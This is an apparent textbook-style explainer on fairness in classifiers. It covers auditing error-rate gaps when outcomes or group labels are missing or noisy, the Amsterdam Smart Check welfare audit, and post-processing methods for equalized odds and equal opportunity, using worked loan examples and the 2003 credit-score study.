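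The bank could avoid the assumption by lending to a random tenth of the people it would normally refuse. In group B that means 58 loans, of which about 42 would go bad. Even then, the estimate of the group's true-positive rate could plausibly fall anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.7.

Arnold and colleagues used the rotation of judges in New York City's bail courts as a source of randomness to audit an algorithm that recommends which defendants to release before trial. Their data covered 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released 73% of the defendants, and only those defendants could commit misconduct, meaning miss a court date or be rearrested. Because a rota assigned the judges, each saw a similar mix of defendants, but some were much more lenient than others. A judge who released everyone would have revealed the misconduct rate for the whole mix, but no judge did. Arnold and colleagues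 therefore plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

They estimated in this way that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. By the same method, they estimated that 22.6% of all white defendants and 21.3% of all Black defendants would be released by the algorithm and then commit misconduct. Dividing the second pair of figures by the first shows that the algorithm recommended release for 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and 49% of the Black defendants who would. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the implied gap in release rates was only about 2 percentage points. An equal opportunity audit limited to these defendants could have missed most of the disparity.

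The weighted average of the two gaps was 7.9 points. Calculated from released defendants alone, without the correction, it was 1.2 points lower, so the uncorrected figure still captured most of the gap. This is somewhat reassuring for auditors who lack a rota of judges. However, New York released nearly three quarters of its defendants, and a lender that refuses most applicants observes outcomes for a much less representative group.

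### Outcomes that record someone's judgement

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. The COMPAS data show whether the police arrested a defendant again, not whether the defendant committed another crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although the police arrest Black people for drug offences more than twice as often. Limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement matters much less for violent crime.

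Fogliato and colleagues considered what would happen if 12% of all white defendants had reoffended without being caught, beyond any such cases among Black defendants. This would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. For white defendants, the measured false-positive rate is 0.23 and the false-negative rate is 0.48. By their formulas, the actual false-positive rate could be from about 0.04 to 0.29, and the actual false-negative rate from about 0.37 to 0.60, depending on how many of the hidden reoffenders COMPAS had rated high-risk. If COMPAS had rated them high-risk as often as it did known reoffenders, the false-positive rate would be about 0.16, and the gap between this rate and that of Black defendants would widen from 0.22 to 0.29.

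For most of the possibilities, the true gaps are larger than the measured ones. Fogliato and colleagues also prove that hidden reoffending among white defendants could narrow one of the two gaps but not both. This weakens a common reading of the impossibility theorems, that the COMPAS gaps are just a by-product of different reoffending rates. Here the reoffending rates are assumed to be equal, and the groups still can't match on both error rates. Northpointe's finding of equal precision is no more certain, since the true precision for white defendants could be as high as 0.94, compared with a measured 0.59.

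Lenders' records can have the same problem. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, borrow an example in which clerks are more lenient about men's repayment deadlines, so more women have late payments on file. Suppose the bank's clerks similarly record a random 100 of group A's 500 defaulters as having repaid, and the bank had approved about 20 of them. Group A now appears to have 600 good payers, of whom 420 got loans, so its true-positive rate falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and half the gap with group B disappears. The false-positive rate stays at 80/400 = 0.20, because the 100 were a random sample of the defaulters. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* proves the corresponding result for choosing thresholds. If the records are wrong in the advantaged group's favour in this way, thresholds that equalise false-positive rates in the data also equalise them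 in reality, but this does not hold for true-positive rates.

### Unknown or unreliable group membership

Auditors often don't know who belongs to which group. American credit card companies, for example, are not allowed to ask applicants their race, yet they have to show that they don't discriminate. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) give this example in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* and study a way to collect the information without learning any individual's group for certain. A random mechanism sometimes replaces the true group in a person's answer with another.

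Suppose the device keeps the answer 75% of the time and switches it otherwise. The people reported as group A would include about 475 good payers, 375 from group A and 100 from group B, and the bank would have approved 360 of them, or 76%. Among those reported as group B, it would have approved 280 of 425, or 66%. Because each reported group contains members of both groups, the true-positive gap appears to be 0.10 instead of 0.20, and the false-positive gap 0.05 instead of 0.10.

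The auditor can undo this because the switching probability is known. Mozannar and colleagues recover the true cell sizes from the reported ones, then solve a set of linear equations for the true rates. The corrected estimate is less precise. In the example, the corrected gap is about twice the raw one, so its interval is also about twice as wide, and the auditor needs about four times as many people to narrow it back to the original width. If the device switched 40% of the answers, the auditor would need about 25 times as many.

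Guessing people's groups from their names and addresses usually blurs the groups too, but nobody knows the exact error rate among the people being audited, and the errors may not be random. If a model such as *STRATA* mistakes some non-white people for white, and the mistakes are unrelated to the bank's decisions, the gap looks smaller than it is. But people from group B who live in rich, mostly group A neighbourhoods may be easier to mistake for group A and also more likely to get loans. If 80 of group B's approved good payers were wrongly placed in group A, the apparent rates would be 480/580 = 0.83 and 160/320 = 0.50, and the gap would grow to 0.33.

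### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Independent audits of systems that governments use are still rare, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes. One of the most detailed audits examined Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and had the city run tests on its own data. Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, which did not include sex or nationality, and flagged those who scored above 0.56. A false positive is an applicant flagged for no good reason, who might have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit.

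The city measured bias by the "false positive share", the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group. This is different from the false-positive rate. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model, except for the true-positive rates, which can be calculated from the other figures.

| Original model | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
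| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false-positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Flagged, out of those who needed investigation (true-positive rate) | 59% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The gap was 4 percentage points on the city's measure and 18 on the false-positive rate, which equalized odds uses. The city's figure is smaller because it divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants in each group by all applicants in that group, not just those who needed no investigation. Only about 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, so dividing by everyone reduced the non-Dutch rate more. The city's measure has a practical advantage because it requires outcomes only for flagged applicants, whom investigators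 check anyway. To calculate the false-positive rate, someone must also find out how many unflagged applicants needed no investigation.

The city's tests gave a different picture at each stage:

| Stage | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | women |
| Original model | non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, nearly twice as often as Western | men, by 14% |
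| Reweighted model, before the pilot | roughly equal | the city attempted no correction |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Dutch | women, by 22% |

To correct the original model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This nearly equalised the false positive share between the two nationality groups, but it widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong. It also widened the gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not been checking.

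In the pilot, the bias by nationality reversed. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at picking the right ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had been labelled worthy of investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with. A low threshold would explain the extra flags but not the reversal. The labels were also doubtful, since they came from past investigations and the city admitted they were open to interpretation.

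Chance may have played a part too. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's reprint of an investigation by MIT Technology Review and its partners. Suppose half of the 1,600 came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, a difference of 3.3 points with an interval of ±3.6, which includes zero. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the difference would be 6.6 points with an interval of ±4.6, which excludes zero. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off, but a pilot of this size would have had little chance of detecting that.

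In November 2023 the city abandoned Smart Check and went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had found in its own tests to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but still includes the city's earlier claim that it treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

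## Equalising a yes/no classifier by changing decisions at random

Hardt and colleagues showed that a bank can close the gap in its error rates between groups without retraining its model. The bank randomly changes some of the model's decisions afterwards, with probabilities that depend on the applicant's group. Researchers call this post-processing because it alters only a finished classifier's outputs. Penn and Patty describe the method as a standard tool for equalising error rates. It still does well in recent tests. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared fairness methods on models trained with synthetic records, which contain added noise to protect privacy, and found that this one behaved much the same however strong the protection was.

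The method is simplest when the classifier outputs only yes or no. The loan example is then small enough to solve by hand.

### Four probabilities

A derived predictor is a rule that computes an adjusted prediction, Ỹ, using only the original prediction, Ŷ, and the person's group, possibly with a random draw. The rule can't use an applicant's income or credit history directly, so any two people in the same group with the same original decision have the same chance of a final yes.

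Two groups and two possible decisions make four kinds of applicant. One probability of a final yes for each kind therefore describes the whole rule:

| Original decision | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | a₁ | b₁ |
| Refused | a₀ | b₀ |

If the bank sets a₁ and b₁ to 1 and a₀ and b₀ to 0, every decision stays the same. If a₁ is 0.7, each approved applicant in group A has a 30% chance of losing the loan. The bank needs data with true outcomes to choose the four numbers. It needs only each new applicant's group and original decision to apply them, as *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) points out for a closely related method.

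### The error rates each group can reach

In group A, the classifier approved 80% of good payers, who now get a final yes with probability a₁, and refused the other 20%, who get one with probability a₀. It approved 20% of defaulters and refused 80%. The new rates are therefore:

new true-positive rate = 0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀

new false-positive rate = 0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀

Four rules for the group involve no chance at all. With the false-positive rate written first, as on the ROC plot, they lead to these points:

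| Rule | a₁ | a₀ | Group A | Group B (using b₁ and b₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Keep every decision | 1 | 0 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.6) |
| Swap every decision | 0 | 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.4) |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Each group can reach exactly the points in the quadrilateral with these four corners. Any choice of a₁ and a₀ is equivalent to picking one of the four rules at random for each applicant, so the resulting point is a weighted average of the corners and lies in the quadrilateral. Conversely, any weighted average of the corners comes from picking among the rules with those weights as probabilities. This gives approved applicants one fixed chance of a final yes, a₁, and refused applicants another, a₀.

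The diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) belongs to every group's region, so the groups always have some points in common. Post-processing can therefore always achieve equalized odds, as *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) also concludes. However, a point on the diagonal is no better than approving people by lottery, and the bank wants the common point that costs it least.

### The linear program

A linear program is a problem of minimising a weighted sum of unknowns that must satisfy linear equations or inequalities. Computers can quickly solve linear programs with many unknowns, and this one has only four.

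If the bank refused all 2,000 applicants, it would make 900 errors, one for each good payer. Approving everyone of a given kind would remove an error for each good payer among them and add one for each defaulter:

| Kind of applicant | Would repay | Would default | Change in errors if all are approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, originally approved | 400 | 100 | −300 |
| Group A, originally refused | 100 | 400 | +300 |
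| Group B, originally approved | 240 | 180 | −60 |
| Group B, originally refused | 160 | 420 | +260 |

Approving a fraction of them at random produces, on average, the same fraction of the change. The expected number of errors is therefore

900 − 300a₁ + 300a₀ − 60b₁ + 260b₀

This is linear because each person's chance of a wrong decision is either the probability of a final yes or one minus it, and the four unknowns are never multiplied together. For equalized odds, the bank minimises this sum subject to two equations, with all four probabilities between 0 and 1:

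0.8a₁ + 0.2a₀ = 0.6b₁ + 0.4b₀ (equal true-positive rates)

0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀ = 0.3b₁ + 0.7b₀ (equal false-positive rates)

For equal opportunity, it drops the lower equation.

Hardt and colleagues are right about linearity, but their printed proof takes a shortcut that is valid only if the chance of changing a decision is the same whatever the original decision was. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) write out the weights directly in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, as the table above does with counts.

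### Solving the example for equalized odds

Equalized odds requires both groups to end at the same point, so that point must lie in both regions. Two corners of group B's region are not also corners of group A's, but group A can reach both. It reaches (0.3, 0.6) with a₁ = 0.7 and a₀ = 0.2, and (0.7, 0.4) with a₁ = 0.3 and a₀ = 0.8. Group B's region therefore lies entirely inside group A's, and the bank can choose any point in it.

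At a common point with false-positive rate f and true-positive rate t, the bank wrongly approves 1,100f defaulters and wrongly refuses 900(1 − t) good payers. A linear sum like this is always smallest at a corner of the region, so the bank has only four points to compare:

| Common point | Defaulters approved | Good payers refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 900 | 55% |
| (0.3, 0.6) | 330 | 360 | 65.5% |
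| (0.7, 0.4) | 770 | 540 | 34.5% |
| (1, 1) | 1,100 | 0 | 45% |

The best is (0.3, 0.6), where group B already is. The bank leaves group B's decisions alone. In group A it keeps each approval with probability 0.7 and turns each refusal into an approval with probability 0.2. On average, this happens to the group's 1,000 applicants:

| Group A | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
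| Approval kept | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| Approval revoked | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Refusal overturned | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Refusal kept | 80 | 320 | 400 |

This gives group A the required rates of 0.6 and 0.3. Of the 250 changed decisions, 200 go from right to wrong. The bank can't limit the changes to defaulters, because a derived predictor can't distinguish them from good payers who received the same original decision. Four in five of the approved applicants would repay, so about four in five of the revocations affect good payers. Group A's errors rise from 200 to 350, group B's decisions stay the same, and overall accuracy drops from 73% to 65.5%.

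### Solving it for equal opportunity

Equal opportunity lets the groups have different false-positive rates, so each can use the lowest one available at the shared true-positive rate. If that shared rate is below 0.6, both groups can reach it just by revoking some approvals. Raising it by 0.01 then approves 9 more good payers and about 4 more defaulters, so the bank should keep raising it. Group B can exceed 0.6 only by overturning refusals, most of which were correct. Each further increase of 0.01 approves 9 more good payers but about 12 more defaulters, so the best shared rate is 0.6.

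Group B is already at (0.15, 0.6). The bank can move group A to the same point by keeping each of group A's approvals with probability 0.75 and leaving every refusal in place. On average, this revokes 125 approvals, 100 of them for people who would repay. Group A's errors rise from 200 to 275, and overall accuracy is 69.25%, compared with 66.5% for the earlier alternative of approving half of group B's refused applicants at random.

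Even this weaker criterion needs a random draw. Without one, group A's true-positive rate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and group B's only 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1. The two rates match only if the bank refuses everyone or approves everyone. The draw is needed because the classifier outputs only yes or no. Hardt and colleagues show that with a continuous score, two fixed thresholds are enough for equal opportunity.

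### Unequal costs and more than two groups

If the two kinds of error aren't equally costly, the bank multiplies each by its cost, and the program stays linear. But the solution can jump from one corner to another as the costs change. Under equalized odds, the bank does best to refuse everyone once lending to a defaulter costs more than 18/11 (about 1.64) times as much as refusing a good payer. It does best to approve everyone once refusing a good payer costs more than 77/36 (about 2.14) times as much as lending to a defaulter.

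The jump can be harmful. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank twice what it earns on a good one. Without a constraint, the bank would still lend to group A's 500 approved applicants, who have an 80% chance of repaying, but not to group B's, who have only a 57% chance. Equalized odds would make it refuse all 2,000 people. The requirement would work much better at a cost ratio of 1.5. An unconstrained bank would still turn away everyone in group B, but under equalized odds its cheapest policy is to lend to all 420 of that group's approved applicants.

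Under equal opportunity, the relative cost of the two errors can also change which group's decisions are adjusted. When a wrongful refusal costs between about 1.3 and 3.4 times as much as a bad loan, the bank's best choice is to leave group A's decisions unchanged and overturn half of group B's refusals. An analyst who weights both errors equally is therefore, in effect, choosing to deny loans to some of group A's good payers.

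Sometimes several solutions are equally good. Awasthi and colleagues point out that when there are as many good payers as defaulters, adding the same amount to all four probabilities leaves the expected number of errors unchanged, provided they all stay between 0 and 1. Two banks with identical data could then adopt different rules that are both optimal.

Each additional group adds two probabilities and, under equalized odds, two equations. The program remains linear, and *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) uses a version of it for groups defined by several attributes together, such as race and sex. The common point must lie in every group's region, so adding a group may shrink the set of available points but cannot enlarge it.

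Regions can also overlap without either containing the other. Suppose there is also a group C of 1,000 applicants, half of whom would repay, for whom the classifier is at (0.1, 0.3). Neither group B nor group C can reach the other's point. The best point common to all three groups is about (0.18, 0.36), where the edges of group B's and group C's regions cross. Group C keeps all its approvals, and one in eleven of its refusals becomes an approval. Group B, which lost nothing with only two groups, now loses about 39% of its approvals, and group A keeps only 42% of its approvals.

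The bank can relax the constraint by allowing some slack, which is the largest gap it will tolerate in either error rate. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, formulate the problem with slack for any number of groups, and it is still a linear program. For the original two groups, a slack of 0.05 would let group A stop at (0.25, 0.65) and raise accuracy from 65.5% to 68%. Their *error_parity* package, published by socialfoundations, works on scores and accepts a separate cost for each kind of error.

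### Fitting the probabilities

As in an audit, the data used to choose the probabilities should be separate from the data used to train the classifier. The result should then be checked on a third set. Pleiss and colleagues kept 10% of their data for tuning and post-processing and another 10% for the final evaluation, while Cruz and Hardt used 20% for each.

Even with separate data, the match is only approximate. If the bank fitted its probabilities on 2,000 applicants, sampling error alone could easily leave a true-positive gap of up to 0.05 in the wider population. The random draws add some more variation. Among 500 good payers in group A, the number approved would average 300 but usually fall between 280 and 320. Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, gives an example on reoffending data where rates that match on the training set differ slightly on the test set, probably for both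 reasons.

Awasthi and colleagues prove that wrong group labels in the fitting data won't make the adjustment widen either gap if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, the labelling errors must be unrelated to the classifier's decisions. Second, for each outcome, the mislabelled shares of the two groups must add up to no more than 1. They also assume that the bank knows each applicant's true group when it later applies the rule. If a random quarter of the bank's group labels were wrong, the bank would underestimate both gaps and change too few decisions. Group A would end at about (0.26, 0.69), so the gaps would shrink from 0.20 and 0.10 to about 0.09 and 0.04.

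That protection no longer holds if the errors are related to the decisions. In the earlier case, where the records place 80 of group B's approved good payers in group A, the bank would overcorrect, and group A's actual rate would drop to 0.49, below group B's 0.60.

Software that makes this adjustment also needs checking. IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018) solves the four-variable program for two groups, but it minimises a sum of error rates that counts each group equally, whatever its size, and it has no setting for the cost of each error. An earlier version, in IBM's *Source code for aif360.algorithms.postprocessing.eq_odds_postprocessing* (2018), makes a more serious mistake by dividing by a group's share of the data where it should divide by the group's base rate. In the loan example, it would equalise the numbers of people approved instead of the rates, with 240 good payers and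 180 defaulters approved in each group. Group A would end at (0.36, 0.48) and group B at (0.3, 0.6), so neither error rate would match. Recalculating the four rates after the adjustment would reveal the mistake.

### Running the draws

Another problem with the later IBM code is that it changes a fixed share of each batch, rounded down, instead of drawing separately for each person. If the bank sent in 500 approved applicants from group A together, the code would revoke 150 approvals. If the bank sent them one at a time, as it might when deciding on applications as they arrive, 30% of one person would round down to zero and every approval would stand.

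Another weakness of separate draws is that people can keep applying until they are approved. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) note in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that even a randomised classifier that is right 99% of the time for each person will probably err within a few hundred attempts. The bank's adjustment is far easier to beat, because an applicant in group A whom the classifier would refuse has a one-in-five chance of approval each time, and so a 67% chance of at least one approval in five applications. If everyone in both groups applied five times with a fresh draw each time, group A's rates would rise to about (0.74, 0.93). Group B faces no draws and would stay at (0.3, 0.6), so the gaps between the groups would be much wider than before the adjustment.

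The bank therefore has to fix each person's draw. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, study how closely a fixed rule can imitate a random one. In their method, as Wu and colleagues describe it, a hash function turns each person's data into a number that looks random but is the same every time, and this number replaces the draw. But two nearly identical applicants can get unrelated numbers and so opposite decisions. Applicants could also get a new draw by changing a small detail of their application, so it would be safer to hash a permanent customer number with a secret key.

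Wu and colleagues also consider using one random number for everybody, which treats similar people alike as far as possible. In group A, there would then be a 20% chance that everyone gets a loan, a 30% chance that nobody does, and a 50% chance that the original decisions stand. This would be a serious problem for the bank, because it makes only one draw and the error rates would be right only on average over many.

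Staff could also abuse the draws by rerunning the program until a friend gets a loan. Nobody could tell from the result, because any single outcome could have come from an honest draw. The bank should set the probabilities and the key before applications arrive, keep the key from anyone with an interest in the decisions, and log every original decision, draw and final decision. Both IBM and Fairlearn let the user set a seed, a starting number that makes the random draws repeatable, which helps an auditor reproduce a run. But in IBM's code the draws restart from the same seed with every batch, so an employee who knew the seed could arrange the file to protect chosen applicants.

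The rule requires each applicant's group at the time of the decision. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* warns that this information may be unavailable or illegal to use. The credit rule described earlier seems to bar American lenders from using this method for race or sex. The guide to Fairlearn adds that in some settings it is unacceptable to give people a guaranteed chance of a yes whatever their data show. The bank's solution for equalized odds gives everyone in group A such a chance, including the applicants least likely to repay.

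After launch, the bank has to keep measuring the error rates, because the four probabilities suit only the population and classifier on which it fitted them. If it improved its model for group B to (0.2, 0.8) but kept the old adjustment, group A would stay near (0.3, 0.6) and the gap would return with the groups reversed. Decisions can also change the outcomes. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* considers tools whose warnings lead someone to intervene. If the intervention prevents a harm the tool correctly predicted, the warning looks like a mistake in the records. The paper proposes the same kind of random changes, but uses them to equalise error rates for the outcomes that would have occurred without the intervention.

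## Equalising a score with separate and randomised thresholds

Adjusting a yes/no classifier is crude because its output doesn't separate strong applicants from marginal ones. When the bank revoked a quarter of group A's approvals to satisfy equal opportunity, applicants with excellent prospects were as likely to lose approval as those who had barely qualified. If the bank also has the model's scores, it can first revoke the approvals nearest the cutoff.

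So far the example's score has had only two values in each group. Suppose those values are averages of the model's actual scores, which are finer. The last column shows the false-positive and true-positive rates the group would have if the bank approved everyone with at least that score.

| Group | Score | Would repay | Would default | Rates at this cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 135 | 15 | (0.03, 0.27) |
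| A | 0.76 | 265 | 85 | (0.20, 0.80) |
| A | 0.26 | 65 | 185 | (0.57, 0.93) |
| A | 0.14 | 35 | 215 | (1, 1) |
| B | 0.57 | 240 | 180 | (0.30, 0.60) |
| B | 0.40 | 80 | 120 | (0.50, 0.80) |
| B | 0.21 | 80 | 300 | (1, 1) |

Approving everyone above 0.5 still produces the original decisions.

### One threshold per group for equal opportunity

To satisfy equal opportunity, the bank sets each group's threshold so that all groups have the same true-positive rate. It chooses the rate that gives the lowest total cost.

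In the example, the best shared rate is 0.80. Group A keeps its cutoff, while group B's falls to 0.40. The bank lends to 200 more people in group B, of whom 80 repay and 120 default, and nobody loses a loan. Accuracy is 71%, compared with 69.25% for the best adjustment of the yes/no decisions. That adjustment refused 100 good payers in group A, because the bank could approve more of group B only by drawing at random from 580 refused applicants, 28% of whom would repay. With the finer score, the bank can identify 200 of them with a 40% chance of repaying. Lending to those 200 reduces accuracy less than turning away good payers in group A, and it spares those payers the burden of the adjustment.

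Hardt and colleagues show how to read the cost of any shared rate off the ROC plot. They draw a straight line that touches a group's curve at the bank's preferred point, sloped so that every point on it costs the bank the same. At any other true-positive rate, the curve lies to the right of the line. The horizontal gap, multiplied by the number of defaulters in the group, gives the extra errors. For group B, the line through (0.30, 0.60) reaches a true-positive rate of 0.80 at a false-positive rate of 0.433, while the curve reaches it at 0.50. The gap of 0.067 times 600 defaulters is 40 extra errors, which account for the whole drop in accuracy from 73% to 71%.

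The gap grows as the shared rate moves away from the group's preferred point in either direction. The total loss therefore has a single low point, which a computer can find by repeatedly comparing two candidate rates and discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one. The best shared rate lies between the lowest and highest of the groups' preferred rates.

Both groups have a cutoff that gives a true-positive rate of exactly 0.80. If a score has few distinct values, there may be no such cutoff, and the bank would then have to choose randomly among people with the same score. With a continuous score, the true-positive rate passes through every value from 0 to 1 as the threshold falls, so some fixed cutoff always gives the target rate. A fixed cutoff also costs the bank the least, provided that a higher score always means a better chance of repayment.

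Real scores come close to this. An example in Fairlearn predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital, with equal true-positive rates for women and men. The software flags every woman who scores above 0.110 and, at random, 37% of women between 0.096 and 0.110. It flags every man above 0.104 and, at random, only 0.2% of men between 0.099 and 0.104.

### Mixing two thresholds for equalized odds

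Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate, so fixed cutoffs work only where the groups' ROC curves meet. In the profiling and wealth cases described earlier, the curves are identical, but a single cutoff puts the groups at different points on the curve. A cutoff of 0 for everyone gave true-positive rates of 0.98 and 0.50. Cutoffs of 1 for the higher-scoring group and −1 for the other give both groups a true-positive rate of 0.84 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 without randomisation.

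Usually the curves cross at a few points, or only at the ends, where the bank refuses or approves everyone. Suppose a score is good at identifying the safest applicants in one group, with a true-positive rate of √f at each false-positive rate f. In a second group it is good at identifying the riskiest, with a true-positive rate of 1 − (1 − f)². These curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 0.38 and a true-positive rate of about 0.62. A lender willing to approve 38% of defaulters could therefore equalise both rates with a fixed cutoff for each group. A lender willing to approve only 10% would have true-positive rates of 0.32 in the first group and 0.19 in the second, and no pair of fixed cutoffs would equalise them at that level.

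Randomly choosing between two thresholds can give a group true and false positive rates that no single threshold gives. If a random half of the group faces a strict threshold and the other half a lenient one, the group's expected rates are the averages of the two thresholds' rates, halfway along the straight line between their points on the ROC curve. Changing the odds moves the group along that line. Together, these lines fill the curve's convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the curve, so the group can reach any point in it.

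In the version Hardt and colleagues propose, people above both thresholds always get a loan, people below both never do, and people in between get one with a fixed probability. To bring group A to (0.30, 0.60), the bank could approve everyone who scores 0.90, half of those who score 0.76 or 0.26, and nobody who scores 0.14. This mixes the points (0.03, 0.27) and (0.57, 0.93) equally.

Other ways of randomising reach the same point. Fairlearn finds the point on group A's curve with the required false-positive rate, here (0.30, 0.84), then moves straight down towards the diagonal. To do this, it would ignore the score for a random 44% of the group and give each of those people a 30% chance of approval. error-parity's *Source code for error_parity.classifiers* uses the same construction.

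| Score in group A | Applicants | Chance of a loan, adjusting yes/no decisions | Chance with two thresholds | Chance with a coin toss that ignores the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 150 | 70% | 100% | 69% |
| 0.76 | 350 | 70% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.26 | 250 | 20% | 50% | 28% |
| 0.14 | 250 | 20% | 0% | 13% |

Each method approves 450 people on average, of whom 300 would repay, so an auditor couldn't distinguish them by error rates alone. The two-threshold method protects the strongest 150 applicants, but it gives people with a 76% chance of repaying the same chance of approval as people with a 26% chance of repaying. With more finely graded scores, the bank can choose among many pairs of thresholds. In their credit study, Hardt and colleagues chose the pair that put the fewest people in the lottery.

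### Why the lowest curve sets the limit

Groups can share a point only if it lies in every group's hull. At a false-positive rate of 0.30, group A can have any true-positive rate from 0.30 to 0.84, but group B can go no higher than 0.60, so the best rate they can share is 0.60. At every false-positive rate, the best shared point lies on the lowest of the groups' curves. (If a curve has dips, the upper edge of its hull is used instead.) Which group's curve is lowest can change with the false-positive rate. In the example with crossing curves, one group's curve is lowest below a rate of 0.38 and the other's is lowest above it.

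The bank still has to choose a point on this frontier. If f and t are the shared false-positive and true-positive rates, its cost per applicant is:

p₀ × (cost of a bad loan) × f + p₁ × (cost of a wrongful refusal) × (1 − t)

Here p₀ is the share of all applicants who would default and p₁ is the share who would repay. Cruz and Hardt include these shares, but the corresponding formula in the 2016 paper leaves them out. With equal costs, leaving out the shares makes the points (0.30, 0.60) and (0.50, 0.80) both cost 0.70, so the bank has no reason to prefer either. With p₀ = 0.55 and p₁ = 0.45, the costs are 0.345 and 0.365, so the bank should choose (0.30, 0.60).

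This is the same point as before, with the same 65.5% accuracy, so the finer score doesn't help when both errors cost the same, but it does when a wrongful refusal costs more than a bad loan. With yes/no decisions, the bank's best choice switched from (0.30, 0.60) to approving everyone once a wrongful refusal cost 2.14 times as much as a bad loan. With the score, (0.50, 0.80) is the best choice for any ratio between about 1.2 and 3.1. More generally, Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score is close to Bayes-optimal, meaning close to the true probability of repayment given everything known about the person, the adjusted rule is close to the best possible under the constraint.

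With many groups, the lowest curve can belong to a small or poorly defined category. When Fairlearn applies equalized odds to the hospital data by race, the shared point lies on or almost on the curves for patients recorded as "Other" and "Unknown". The software ignores the score for 7% of white patients, 11% of African American patients, 31% of Hispanic patients and 45% of Asian patients, whose curve is the highest. It flags each of these patients at random with a probability of 51%. An Asian patient with the lowest possible score would therefore have a 23% chance of being flagged, compared with 4% for a white patient. Before accepting such a result, the analyst should check whether the lowest curve is actually that low or only looks that way because the category contains few people.

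### The 2003 credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues compared these rules using data from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Federal Reserve staff combined the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people with personal information held by the Social Security Administration. TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency, drew the records in June 2003 and updated them in December 2004.

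The score was TransUnion's TransRisk, which runs from 300 to 850. It is often called a FICO score because, as Responsibly's *Demo* explains, TransUnion based it on a model from the company FICO. Hardt and colleagues divided people into Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white groups. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account during the following 18 to 24 months. The calculation needed only the size of each group, the distribution of its scores and the share of people at each score who didn't default.

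The imaginary lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting. The study compared its profit under five rules:

| Rule | How the lender sets cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% of its members don't default | 100% |
| Single threshold | The score at which 82% of people overall don't default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One cutoff per group, so that equal shares of non-defaulters qualify | 92.8% |
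| Equalized odds | Two cutoffs per group with a lottery between them, so that equal shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One cutoff per group, so that equal shares of each group qualify | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit, and equalized odds costs 19.8%. The score separates good payers from defaulters best among white people. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use that accuracy to turn away more white defaulters while approving the same share of good payers in every group. Equalized odds costs more because it doesn't allow this: the lender has to operate at a point beneath all four groups' ROC curves.

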